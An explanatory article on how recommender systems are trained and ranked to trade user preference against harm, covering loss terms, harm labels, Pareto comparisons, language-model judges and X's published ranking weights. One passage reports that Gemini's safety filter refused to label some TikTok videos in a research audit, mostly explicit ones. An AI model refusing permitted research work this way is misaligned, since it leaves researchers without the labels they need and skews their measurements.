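# Training recommender systems to balance user preference against harm

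## How a recommender is trained and where harm can enter the objective

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders items for a particular user, such as films on a streaming service, posts in a social feed, or products in a shop. Unlike a search engine, it doesn't need a query. Most recommenders predict what each person will do (click, watch, like, buy) and put the items that person is most likely to act on at the top. Some of what people click on is bad for them or for others, so engineers add a second goal, keeping harm low, alongside showing people what they want.

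Satisfying user preferences and limiting harm require different data. A preference signal is any evidence of what a user wants, such as a click, a rating or a survey answer. A harm label is a number or a yes/no mark that records whether or how much an item is harmful, or would be if shown to a given person.

### From catalogue to feed

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) outlines a design that many commercial systems share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a retrieval stage narrows the catalogue, which can hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit that person. A heavier model then predicts how the user would respond to each item, a formula combines the predictions into one score per item, and the system sorts by score. Finally, a re-ranking stage reorders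 or removes items, for instance to stop one source from filling the screen. According to Meta (2023), Instagram's Explore page roughly follows this design, with two ranking stages between retrieval and re-ranking.

Retrieval has to be fast, so the standard design is the two-tower model, as *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) explains. One neural network turns the user into a list of numbers $p_u$, another turns the item into a list $q_i$, and the score is their inner product, $s(u,i) = p_u^\top q_i$. Suppose each list had two entries, one for comedy and one for horror. A user at (0.9, 0.1) would score 0.72 with a comedy at (0.8, 0) and 0.18 with a horror film at (0.1, 0.9). In a real system, the entries are learned in training and rarely have such clear meanings.

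A feed might score posts as pClick + 2 × pShare, where pClick and pShare are the predicted probabilities that the user will click and share the post. Post A, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, scores 0.50. Post B, with 0.25 and 0.04, scores 0.33, so A ranks first. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) drew on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. They report that the core of a ranking algorithm is typically a linear combination like this one, though the full version often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments.

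Some newer systems drop the separate stages. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from the video company Kuaishou, presents a single generative model that produces the recommended items directly. But generative models have not displaced the older design. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) describes them as commonly used for retrieval, with a separate ranker downstream.

### What the model learns from

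The raw material is a log. Each record pairs a user with an item and carries a label $y$, which is 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. A common choice, and the one from which Huang, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Centric Multi-Objective Learning Framework for Responsible Recommendation Systems*, start, is

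$$l(x) = -y \log f(x) - (1-y)\log(1-f(x)),$$

where $f(x)$ is the predicted probability of a click on record $x$. If the user clicked and the prediction was 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If the prediction was 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Over a great many records this pulls the predictions towards what people did. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the click did the person any good.

The log is also a skewed record of behaviour. De Pasquale and colleagues describe four distortions. People choose what to react to, so the records are not a random sample of their tastes (selection bias). They cannot click on items the system never showed them, so a missing click may only mean that they never saw the item (exposure bias). Items near the top attract clicks because of their placement (position bias), and people imitate others (conformity bias). The recommender's own output then shapes the next batch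 of logs, which lets small errors compound.

Statisticians can correct for some of that. A deeper problem, which better logging would not fix, is that people often do things they would rather not do. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied the bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

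Their mathematical version gives each user two selves. After each item, there is a probability $q$ that the reflective self still wants more, and a probability $p$ that the impulsive self takes the next item automatically, whether or not the reflective self has had enough. If $q$ is 0.9, the user wants ten items on average. Impulse then adds an average of one more item if $p$ is 0.5, or nine more if $p$ is 0.9. An operator tracking session length would count the increase from 11 items to 19 as a success, even though the user wanted none of the eight extra items.

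Field studies suggest that the gap is real, at least on one platform. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each of them, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Users did not prefer the political tweets the ranking selected. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) later studied the same platform, now called X, in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. According to *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, they surveyed 715 users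 about their values and found that the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values than posts that matched them.

Clicks are still quite useful for ranking. According to Cunningham and colleagues, when Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. That result alone is weak evidence, because the potato-chip argument casts doubt on time spent as a measure. But several platforms also told the workshop that users with chronological feeds came back less, which is harder to dismiss because, in the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app.

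Operators can supplement behavioural data with surveys and the judgements of paid raters. On Facebook Reels, Meta (2026) asked viewers how well a video matched their interests. Viewers confirmed only 48.3% of the matches identified by its existing rules for inferring interests. A model trained on the survey answers raised this precision to 63.2%. Survey answers are scarce, so platforms have to predict them for users who were never asked. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlate with the real answers at only about 0.2.

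### Four places to put harm

Many of the workshop's participants found that scores for item quality in their data often fell as predicted engagement rose, and some saw this most strongly in political and health content. Where that holds, maximising clicks selects for poorer items. If harm were unrelated to engagement, a recommender trained on clicks would show harmful items about as often as they occur in the catalogue. Engineers have to deliberately counteract the bias towards poorer items, which they can do at four points.

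The training data is the earliest place to account for harm. Engineers can leave out records of harmful items or make them count for less. Huang and colleagues built a framework called MoRec that handles revenue, fairness and popularity bias by giving each record a sampling weight. A record with twice the weight turns up twice as often in training, and the model itself needs no changes. A version for harm would lower a record's weight as its harm label rises. This method is indirect because it reduces the evidence that people click on harmful videos without training the model to recognize harm. The model may well give a new harmful video a high score because it resembles popular harmless ones.

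A more direct route is the training loss. Engineers add a term that grows when a harmful item gets a high score, for example

$$l(x) + \lambda\, h\, f(x),$$

where $h$ is the harm label and $\lambda$ sets how much harm counts. Take a harmful item ($h=1$) that users always click. The click loss alone is smallest when $f = 1$. With $\lambda = 2$ the total becomes $-\log f + 2f$, which is smallest at $f = 0.5$. The penalty has halved the item's score. It has also changed what the score means: 0.5 is no longer an estimate of the chance of a click, and any later formula that treats it as one will go wrong. Generative recommenders offer a similar opening. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes a shared pattern among deployed systems, in which developers first train the model to predict the next item and then train it further against a reward, and a harm penalty can go into that reward.

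Engineers can instead leave the predictions alone and change the ranking formula. If post A from the earlier example has a predicted harm of 0.20 and post B has one of 0.01, subtracting harm from each post's score lowers A from 0.50 to 0.30 and B from 0.33 to 0.32, so B now ranks first. This is common practice. Cunningham and colleagues write that most platforms give substantial ranking weight to quality scores, a category in which they include toxicity, nudity and spam.

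Last, a filter after scoring removes any item whose harm label is too high or that the user has asked not to see. This filter is easy to explain and check, but it can only choose among the items that retrieval supplied, so if most of those are harmful, few are left to show the user. Partly for this reason, some systems also filter earlier. Meta (2026) lists eligibility filtering among the components of its retrieval software, SilverTorch.

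Of these four, only the changes to the data and the loss count as training the recommender, because only they alter the parameters of the model that predicts preference. The formula and the filter work on finished predictions. They may rely on a trained harm classifier, but the preference model is the same with or without them, and engineers can adjust them without retraining it. The difference can be hard to see from outside. In SilverTorch, hand-written and trained parts take the same form in the code, so an auditor would have to ask which parameters training changes. A filter also affects the next preference model, because the items it removes collect no clicks and that model learns from a log with those gaps.

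### Comparing systems on two goals

Any of these routes will usually leave a team with several candidate systems, some better on quality and some on harm. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on one. A system is Pareto-optimal if no other system dominates it, which means that any system that does better on one goal does worse on the other. The set of Pareto-optimal systems is called the Pareto front.

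Here are five invented models. Quality is NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the system places items the user is known to like high in the top ten. Harm is the share of the top ten items with a harm label.

| Model | Quality (higher is better) | Harm (lower is better) | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 12% | Yes |
| B | 0.40 | 7% | Yes |
| C | 0.37 | 8% | No: B dominates it |
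| D | 0.34 | 3% | Yes |
| E | 0.30 | 3% | No: D dominates it |

For anyone who cares only about these two numbers, C and E are not worth deploying. The front alone is not enough to choose among A, B and D. Moving from A to B lowers quality by 0.02 and removes 5 percentage points of harm. Moving from B to D lowers quality by three times as much and removes 4 points. Whether the second step is worthwhile depends on how severe the harm is, which the table doesn't show. Someone has to set a harm limit, and a limit of 10% would lead to B while a limit of 5% would lead to D.

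A model can also be on the Pareto front and still be a poor recommender. Suppose a sixth model shows everyone the same ten weather reports, with a quality of 0.02 and no harm. None of the other five dominates it, so it is on the front. Huang and colleagues raise the same problem for fairness, noting that a Pareto-efficient system may favor fairness so heavily that accuracy collapses.

Averaging the two scores does not solve the problem, because an average of scores on different scales is not meaningful just because both run from 0 to 1. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, give an example with three models scored on relevance and fairness. The fairest model has the highest average, at 0.55 against 0.50 for the runner-up, but the runner-up is much closer to the midpoint of the Pareto front, where the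 two goals have equal weight (a distance of 0.38 against 0.58).

Researchers first balanced accuracy against goals other than reducing harm. *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (Jannach, 2022) traces the field from 1990s systems that aimed only at accuracy, through work on diversity from about 2001, to more recent attempts to balance users' interests against revenue, fairness and sellers' needs. *HiMARS* (2026) still pairs accuracy with diversity. Work on harm came later. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues, 2025) notes that sensitive and harmful content has had less attention than bias and fairness, and that most existing work on harm is either theory or audits with fake profiles.

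Anyone judging such a system needs to ask whether it measures harm well, whether its trade-off is defensible, and whether the result holds for every group of users. The comparisons in the table depend heavily on the measurement. If the harm labels cover every harmful item that C shows but only half of those that B shows, B's true figure is 14%. A then dominates B, and C belongs on the front, although it looked like an obvious reject. The trade-off needs an argument from outside the table, as the choice between B and D showed. B's 7% could also be an average of 5% for the nine users in ten who are adults and 25% for the one in ten who is a minor. Such differences occur in practice. 404 Media reported that, in the study by Epstein and colleagues, the feed's pull towards infuriating posts was stronger for Democrats.

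## Deciding what counts as harm and measuring it

The comparison of models A to E took the harm labels as given, but someone has to decide what a label records. It can describe the item, a mismatch between the item and a particular person, that person's complaint, or something that happens to the person later. The same video can be harmful under one definition and harmless under another.

### What a harm label can record

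Labelling the item is the simplest option. A platform writes rules, people or software check each item against them, and the label applies to every viewer. Saffari and Pierri (2026) took this approach in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*. They ran accounts that posed as users aged 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden, and had a language model check a sample of the videos against 13 categories based on TikTok's guidelines. When the Italian accounts posing as 40-year-olds only scrolled, the model marked 37% of their videos as harmful. But more than 70% of those videos fell into categories, such as sexually suggestive content, that TikTok permits for adults and restricts for minors. Because an item label is the same for both audiences, it overstates harm to adults or understates harm to minors.

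A mismatch label applies to a particular item shown to a particular person. A film in which a dog dies is fine for most viewers but very upsetting for a few. The label can also change from week to week. *First, do no harm* (Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues, 2026) describes a re-ranking method for users who show signs of suicidal thinking, which moves risky items down and therapeutic ones up according to how vulnerable the user currently is. The method has so far been tested only in simulations. Mismatch labels are difficult to assign because they require facts about the person. A platform that doesn't know about a user's phobia will record no mismatch, and finding out may be intrusive. Stray and colleagues note that privacy is a reason against inferring that a user has a disease, even when early information might help that user.

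When users press "report" or "not interested", the platform does not have to guess which items they object to. This negative feedback is specific to each user and easy to collect. However, it arrives only after the user has seen the item, and a user who scrolls past in distress leaves no label. Some of the feedback is also unrelated to harm, since people press "not interested" on videos that merely bore them.

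The most serious gap in user feedback is content that harms people who enjoy it. Stray and colleagues give the example of someone with an eating disorder who wants to watch dieting videos. That person is unlikely to complain and may well watch to the end, so training on watch time would reward the recommendation. If a platform can infer the disorder, and research indicates that the videos make it worse, its staff have to decide whether they may, or even must, override what the user asked for, and more feedback from that user won't settle the question.

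The remaining option is to measure outcomes, such as overuse or declining well-being, which are arguably what people ultimately care about. Stray and colleagues cite one experiment in which people who deactivated their social media accounts for four weeks reported better well-being, and another in which a period of abstinence reduced later use, which suggests that habit and poor self-control contribute to use. However, most such studies can't separate the recommender's effects from those of the rest of the product, and researchers have found that broadcast television is also habit-forming, even though it isn't personalised. Outcomes are also hard to turn into training data, because staying up until 3 a.m. to watch 200 cooking videos can be a problem even when no single video deserves a harm label.

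All four are proxies, and a proxy tends to become a less accurate measure once a system optimises for it (Goodhart's law). A team can reduce this risk by training on one kind of label and monitoring another, for example by training on mismatches and monitoring well-being through user surveys.

### From a parents' guide to a risk score

*SafeCRS* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed public example of a mismatch label that a computer can calculate. Its benchmark, SafeRec, combines requests for recommendations on Reddit with safety information on 24,408 films and 9,722 games. Each request is paired with one trait, meaning a sensitivity such as an aversion to gore. There are 20 traits for films and 10 for games, and some are very rare in the data.

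The traits are plausible but invented. A language model reads the conversation and picks a trait from the list, and the software then adds a matching sentence to the user's message. In one case, a user who had just watched *Manchester by the Sea* wanted something similarly powerful. The language model chose a sensitivity to portrayals of mental health, and the software added a request to avoid films that stigmatise mental illness, although the user had not asked for this.

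Hao and colleagues score films using two sources. The first is the IMDb Parent Guide, which grades a film as none, mild, moderate or severe on five dimensions: sex and nudity, violence and gore, profanity, alcohol and drugs, and frightening scenes. These grades become severities $s_i$ from 0 to 3. The second is DoesTheDogDie, a website where visitors vote on more specific warnings, such as whether a pet dies or a character uses a needle.

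Each trait has a weight $w_i$ for each of the five dimensions. A language model proposed which dimensions mattered for which trait, and the researchers checked the result by hand. The first part of the score is a weighted average, divided by 3 so that it runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{guide risk} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{3\sum_i w_i}.$$

A hypothetical ghost story has mild violence (1), severe frightening scenes (3) and mild profanity (1). For someone averse to gore, violence has a weight of 1, frightening scenes 0.3 and everything else 0. For someone who avoids horror, frightening scenes have a weight of 1, violence 0.3 and everything else still 0.

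| Trait | Calculation | Guide risk |
|---|---|---|
| Averse to gore | (1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3) / (3 × 1.3) | 0.49 |
| Avoids horror | (0.3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (3 × 1.3) | 0.85 |

A film counts as unsafe if its risk is at least 0.66, just under the two-thirds score of a film graded moderate on every dimension that matters for the trait. So the ghost story is safe for the first person and unsafe for the second.

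Then comes the override. Each trait has a list of DoesTheDogDie warnings, and if any of them applies to the film, the risk becomes 1 whatever the guide risk was:

$$\text{final risk} = \max(\text{guide risk}, \text{trigger}),$$

where the trigger is 1 if a listed warning applies and 0 if none does. Ghosts are on the list for people who avoid horror, so the 0.85 becomes 1. The list for gore includes damage to teeth. If the ghost story has one broken tooth, and the site records it, the film's risk for the gore-averse viewer jumps from 0.49 to 1. For some traits the override does all the work. All five weights are zero for people who can't bear to see animals harmed, because no dimension of the Parent Guide covers that.

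The game version instead uses ratings from the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which consist of an age category and descriptors such as "Blood and Gore". If a descriptor matches the player's trait, the age category sets the risk: 0.2 for Everyone, 0.4 for Everyone 10+, 0.6 for Teen, 0.8 for Mature and 1 for Adults Only. If no descriptor matches, the risk is 0.

The threshold is still 0.66, so no game rated Teen or below can be a violation for any trait. For example, a Teen game with a "Blood" descriptor has a risk of 0.6 for a player averse to gore, and the benchmark counts it as safe. A single specific warning is enough to rule out a film, but a game with such a warning can still count as safe because of its age rating.

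This makes the film and game results hard to compare. When Hao and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 without special training, 35% of the films in its top five broke the user's constraint, but only 4% of the games did. At least part of that difference probably comes from the scoring rule.

### Scoring a whole list

Once each item has a yes/no verdict, there are several ways to score a list. Let $v_k$ be 1 if the item at rank $k$ is unsafe for this user and 0 otherwise. Hao and colleagues define the safety violation ratio (SVR) and a version that gives more weight to the top of the list, sensitivity DCG (S-DCG):

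$$\text{SVR@}K = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k, \qquad \text{S-DCG@}K = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{v_k}{\log_2(k+1)}.$$

*Sustainability Evaluation Metrics for Recommender Systems* (Felfernig, Garber and colleagues, 2025) defines a platform's harmful item exposure rate as the share of all recommended items, across all users, that are on a list of flagged items, such as misinformation or hate speech. The list is the same for every user.

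Here is one invented list of five films for the person who avoids horror.

| Rank | Film | Unsafe for this user? | Flagged for everyone? | Rank weight in S-DCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ghost story | Yes | No | 1.00 |
| 2 | Romantic comedy | No | No | 0.63 |
| 3 | Documentary with false medical claims | No | Yes | 0.50 |
| 4 | Slasher film | Yes | No | 0.43 |
| 5 | Family drama | No | No | 0.39 |

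SVR@5 is 2/5, or 0.40. S-DCG@5 is 1.00 + 0.43 = 1.43. If this were the only user, the harmful item exposure rate would be 1/5, or 0.20. Swapping the ghost story with the family drama leaves SVR@5 at 0.40 but lowers S-DCG@5 to 0.82, because the user is less likely to reach rank 5.

The exposure rate counts only the documentary, and the other two measures count only the ghost story and the slasher film. A platform trying to limit both misinformation and phobia triggers therefore needs both kinds of measure. All three reduce severity to a yes/no verdict, so films with risks of 0.67 and 1 count the same. S-DCG scores also aren't comparable between lists of different lengths, because the maximum is 2.95 for a list of five and 4.54 for a list of ten.

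### When the labels are wrong

Hao and colleagues asked people to check 50 film cases from the SafeRec benchmark. The added sentences sounded natural, averaging 4.44 out of 5, and the traits fitted the users 93.3% of the time. More worryingly, the benchmark's "correct" answers respected the constraint in only 74% of cases. These answers are films that Reddit users recommended, minus any that the risk score marks as unsafe.

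Hao and colleagues write that these answers "rarely conflict" with the constraint, but they conflict in 13 of 50 cases, which is not rare. The sample is also small, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of answers that don't conflict runs from about 60% to 84%.

Errors like these distort training. A recommender earns credit for naming a film in the answer key. If the film breaks the constraint but the risk score misses the violation, the recommender receives no penalty, and training reinforces the mistake that the benchmark is meant to prevent.

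They distort testing in the same direction. Suppose there are 100 test cases with one correct film each, and 26 of those films break the constraint. A recommender that names only the 74 suitable films has a recall of 0.74. One that names all 100 has a recall of 1.00, and its SVR for the 26 unsuitable films is zero. The second recommender therefore scores higher on quality and the same on safety.

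A second human check is more reassuring. Raters examined 150 top-ten lists from two models that Hao and colleagues had trained on SafeRec, and found violations in under 0.5% of the recommendations. The two checks' error rates aren't directly comparable, because the first counted cases and the second counted single films. But the second check suggests that the models' low violation rates don't just result from a faulty risk score.

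Some films have a missing or incomplete entry in one of the sources. Hao and colleagues treat these films as unsafe, because if they counted as safe, a model could avoid every penalty by recommending obscure titles that nobody has graded. This rule puts new and niche films at a disadvantage, including many harmless ones.

This rule may not apply to the published scores. For the smallest model that Hao and colleagues trained, 91.7% of the top ten films had complete information. If the other 8.3% counted as violations, SVR@10 would be at least 0.083, but the reported figure is 0.0006. Perhaps the rule applies only during training. The same model's S-DCG@10 of 0.35 is also inconsistent with the reported SVR@10, because by definition S-DCG@10 can't exceed ten times SVR@10, which is 0.006 here. Anyone who uses these measures should report how many items had complete information alongside the violation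 rate, and say which items each figure includes.

### Warnings written by the audience

DoesTheDogDie is also the basis of one of two datasets that Kovacs and colleagues released in 2025. They matched its warnings to MovieLens, a large public collection of film ratings. The combined dataset covers 32,604 films, 162,541 users, about 22.9 million ratings and 137 kinds of warning. A warning applies if at least 75% of the votes are "yes" and doesn't apply if at least 75% are "no". Otherwise, it counts as unclear.

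Disagreement is a minor problem, since only 36,080 pairs of film and warning are unclear. The larger problem is that 3.5 million pairs, or 79% of the total, have no votes. Warnings apply to 3.5% of pairs if a researcher counts those without votes as "no", but to 16% if the researcher leaves them out. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, since people are more likely to vote on a warning that seems relevant to the film.

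The second dataset comes from Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction site where the community tags the stories. The dataset has 306,111 works, 1.3 million users, 45.9 million likes (which the site calls kudos) and 36 kinds of warning. The most common warning is pornography, which applies to 57% of the works. Many readers presumably want it, so it would be a mistake to treat the tag as a harm label for everyone. Kovacs and colleagues argue more generally that platforms should let users avoid sensitive content rather than ban it outright.

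They also used the data to check whether recommenders amplify sensitive content. Their measure divides the share of a user's recommendations that carry a given warning by the share of the user's history that carries the same warning, then subtracts 1. If 20% of the films someone liked carry a gore warning and 15% of their recommendations do, the amplification is −25%. For 1,000 users from each dataset, they compared personalised recommendations with random ones and with a list of the most popular items. The personalised recommendations amplified warnings the least in both datasets.

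That seems to conflict with the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues, in which engagement-based ranking selected angrier posts. One possible reason is that ratings and kudos record approval, whereas engagement also includes clicks that people regret. The recommenders in this test were also weak. The personalised film model placed under 1% of the relevant films in its top ten. The test is therefore limited evidence about a commercial feed, which presumably predicts its users far better.

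### Language models as judges

Community warnings work for films, which stay in circulation for decades. But a video platform constantly receives new material, and a classifier trained on last year's dangerous challenges may not recognise this year's. Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025) tried a more flexible method in *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*. They showed a language model two items at a time and asked which was more harmful, allowing "none" as an answer. An item gains a point each time the model picks it, and the items with the most points go to the bottom of the list.

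The main test used descriptions of YouTube videos in six categories of harm: misinformation, hate and harassment, addictive content, clickbait, sexual content and physical danger. The researchers made 100 lists of 20 videos for each of several levels of harm. They compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with two standard classifiers, Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool. The table gives results for lists with six harmful videos, with fractions of the list converted into positions.

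| Method | Average position of the first harmful video |
|---|---|
| Original order | 2.9 |
| Perspective | 3.5 |
| OpenAI moderation tool | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, no definition of harm | 5.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a definition | 5.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with examples of harm | 5.4 |
| Perfect sorting | 15.0 |

The language model was better than both classifiers, but much closer to the original order than to a perfect one. (Oak and colleagues also report the share of harmless videos in the top ten, but those figures are unreliable. For lists with only two harmful videos, the share can't be lower than 0.8, and they give 0.485 for the original order.)

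The comparison is also a little unfair to the classifiers. Oak and colleagues used Perspective's toxicity score, which is a poor guide to clickbait or gambling. On a dataset of toxic comments, with the same share of harmful items, Perspective did much better, placing the first toxic comment at position 13.4 on average, against 8.7 for the best version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They suspect that Perspective's developers had trained it on the same data. On hate speech, all the methods did about equally well. The choice of language model matters too, as Llama 2 did worse than OpenAI's moderation tool on the YouTube videos. In this study, the advantage of language models seems to be that they can handle kinds of harm that nobody trained a classifier to find.

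Comparing pairs has two practical drawbacks. It requires many questions, since a list of 20 items contains 190 pairs, or 380 questions if the model sees each pair in both orders. It also ranks the items without measuring how harmful they are. The least harmful video in a terrible list still goes to the top, and the ranking doesn't show whether 5% or 50% of the list is harmful, so measures such as SVR need a separate judgment on each item.

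Saffari and Pierri asked for that kind of verdict and compared the answers with people's. Two native speakers per country labelled 300 TikTok videos between them and agreed on 80.3%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People who apply the same written rules to the same videos therefore still disagree quite often, which limits how accurate any model can appear.

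The best of four language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a kappa of 0.42 against the joint verdict the annotators reached after settling their differences. Its input was eight frames from each video, the caption and a transcript. It identified 52 of the 100 harmful videos it classified and wrongly flagged 24 of the 190 harmless ones. With text alone its kappa was 0.17, which suggests that Oak and colleagues lost a lot of accuracy by using only descriptions. Much stronger models are now available, so repeating these tests today may well produce fewer errors.

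Gemini's safety filter refused to judge about 1.1% of the videos in the main audit, but the rate varied by topic. It refused 4.8% of the videos that the researchers had found by searching for nudity and almost none of those found by searching for gambling. A team that drops refusals from its count will therefore underestimate the amount of the most explicit material. Sending refused videos to a person for review is safer.

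The format of the input changes the measured amount of harm. When Saffari and Pierri gave Gemini the same 5,108 videos in two formats, it marked 29.7% as harmful when given frames and text, and 33.6% when given the full video. A platform with a 30% limit on harmful videos would pass only if it used frames and text.

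## Combining preference and harm in one weighted score

Once a team has harm labels, the simplest way to act on them is to add harm to the quantity that training already minimises. The result is a weighted sum, or scalarisation:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{pref}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{harm}}(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the preference loss (for example, the click loss averaged over the log), $L_{\text{harm}}$ grows as the model gives higher scores to harmful items, and $\lambda$ is the weight. A team can do much the same after training by ranking items on predicted engagement minus $\lambda$ times predicted harm.

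The weight $\lambda$ sets how much preference loss is acceptable for each unit of harm removed. If $\lambda$ is 2, a change that removes one unit of harm is worth making as long as it adds less than two units of preference loss. In the ranking version, one unit of predicted harm cancels out $\lambda$ units of predicted engagement.

The five invented models from the first section show how the rate $w$ determines which model scores highest. Each model's score is its quality minus $w$ times its harm, with harm in percentage points. Model A scores 0.42 − 12w, B scores 0.40 − 7w and D scores 0.34 − 3w. B overtakes A once $w$ passes 0.004, because B has 0.02 less quality but 5 points less harm. D overtakes B once $w$ passes 0.015. C and E never win, since another model dominates each of them. A team that sets $w$ at 0.01 gets B and implicitly values avoiding one percentage point of harm at 0.01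 of NDCG.

A weighted score is appealing partly because ordinary training software can minimise a single number, and because one weight controls the balance between preference and harm. The main alternative is to set a harm limit and maximise quality within it.

### Why the nominal weight misleads

The effect of a weight depends on the units of the score it multiplies. In the example above, $w$ was 0.01 with harm in percentage points. If the team recorded harm as a share from 0 to 1, it would need a weight of 1 to get the same choices. Changing the classifier can also change the weight's effect. If the old harm scores ran from 0.4 to 0.6 and the new ones run from 0 to 1, harm moves the ranking about five times as much at the same weight.

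A signal's influence on the score depends as much on how rare the signal is as on its weight. Suppose a feed gives a like a weight of 1 and a report a weight of −400. From one post to the next, the predicted chance of a like typically varies by 4 percentage points, and the predicted chance of a report by 1 in 50,000. The like term then varies by 0.04 and the report term by 400 × 0.00002 = 0.008, so reports have a fifth as much influence as likes even though their weight is 400 times as large.

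A term that is the same for every candidate can't change their order, so a rough measure of a term's influence is its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its prediction across the candidates. Engineers can also divide each term by its standard deviation before weighting it, as some do when they train language models on several rewards. This makes the weights comparable, but someone still has to decide how much harm matters. When almost no candidate is harmful, the harm term's standard deviation can be tiny, and dividing by it mostly magnifies noise.

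The rarity of harmful records also causes a problem in the training loss. If 1 record in 1,000 is harmful, the penalty $\lambda h f(x)$ from the first section averages at most 0.001$\lambda$ per record, while the click loss might average 0.3. The two terms are similar in size only when $\lambda$ is around 300. At that weight, a harmless video mislabelled as harmful receives the same large penalty as a harmful one, which also lowers the scores of similar videos.

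### The weights X publishes

X, formerly Twitter, provides an unusually detailed public example. In August 2026 it released the code for its "For You" feed, including the weight given to each signal, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the system first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. A model called Phoenix then makes about 60 predictions for each one, such as the probability that the viewer will like it, reply to it or report it. A separate step multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results. After some adjustments, the system keeps 50 posts and the viewer gets 35 of them.

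X applies these weights after training its prediction model, Phoenix, so changing a weight doesn't change the model's parameters. X uses this weighted sum for ranking, not as the training loss described at the start of this section.

The table compares three sets of weights. The August figures come mainly from Social Media Today's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026). The December figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who follows each release of the code. The 2023 weights for likes and replies come from *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, and the 2023 penalties come from Tweet Hunter's *Understanding the X Algorithm*.

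| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | 5 (assumed) |
| "Not interested" | −74 | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute | −74 | −59 | −58.8 |
| Block | −74 | −31 | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |
| *Price of one report in likes* | 738 | 468 | 331 |
| *Price of one report in replies* | 27 | 47 | 47 |

In 2023 a single weight covered mutes, blocks and requests to see a post or profile less often. Mick doesn't give the December weight for an ordinary reply, but it is probably still 5, as it was in August. He gives 20 for a reply between people who follow each other, which equals the August total of 5 plus a bonus of 15.

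Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 2% chance of replying to it. With the August weights, the post earns 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the like and 0.02 × 5 = 0.10 for the reply, a total of 0.15. The score is then reduced by 234 times the probability that the viewer reports the post, so it falls below zero once that probability passes 0.15/234, or about 1 in 1,560. With the December weights, the total before the report penalty is 0.17 and the threshold is about 1 in 1,370.

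The 2023 release was the first time a major social media platform had published its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The structure was the same: predicted probabilities, multiplied by weights and added up. With the 2023 weights, the example post starts at 0.32 and drops below zero at about 1 in 1,150. So the post could carry a higher risk of a report in 2023 than in August 2026, even though the penalty was 58% larger, because replies earned so much more. (The 2023 formula also gave 75 points for a reply that the author then engaged with, which would raise the tolerable risk further.)

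The penalty for a predicted "not interested" is just as easy to misread. Mick reports that X raised it four times between August and early December, by 29% in all. If the reply weight is still 5, the penalty rose from the equivalent of 8.6 replies to 11.1. But it fell from the equivalent of 86 likes to 79, because X raised the weight of a like by 42%.

The weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not counts of the likes or reports a post has already received. JOPR calls it a myth that one report cancels out 468 likes, a claim that spread after the August release. A report also doesn't subtract a fixed amount from the post's score for everyone else, although reports may still affect later training or moderation. JOPR cites an explanation in the code that the weights partly reflect how often people take each action, because a rare action needs a large weight to have any effect.

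All of that is right, but the ratio still describes the trade between likes and reports across the whole feed, even though it doesn't describe one post's tally. If Phoenix's predictions are accurate, the scores added up over a million viewings equal the points that the real likes, replies and reports would earn. Ranking by these scores therefore gives up as many as 468 expected likes to avoid one expected report. The ratio is a poor guide to how serious X considers a report, though, because the weight also reflects how rare reports are. The other penalties don't look like a scale of severity either. Blocking someone is more drastic than muting them, yet a predicted block lowers a post's score about half as much as a predicted mute.

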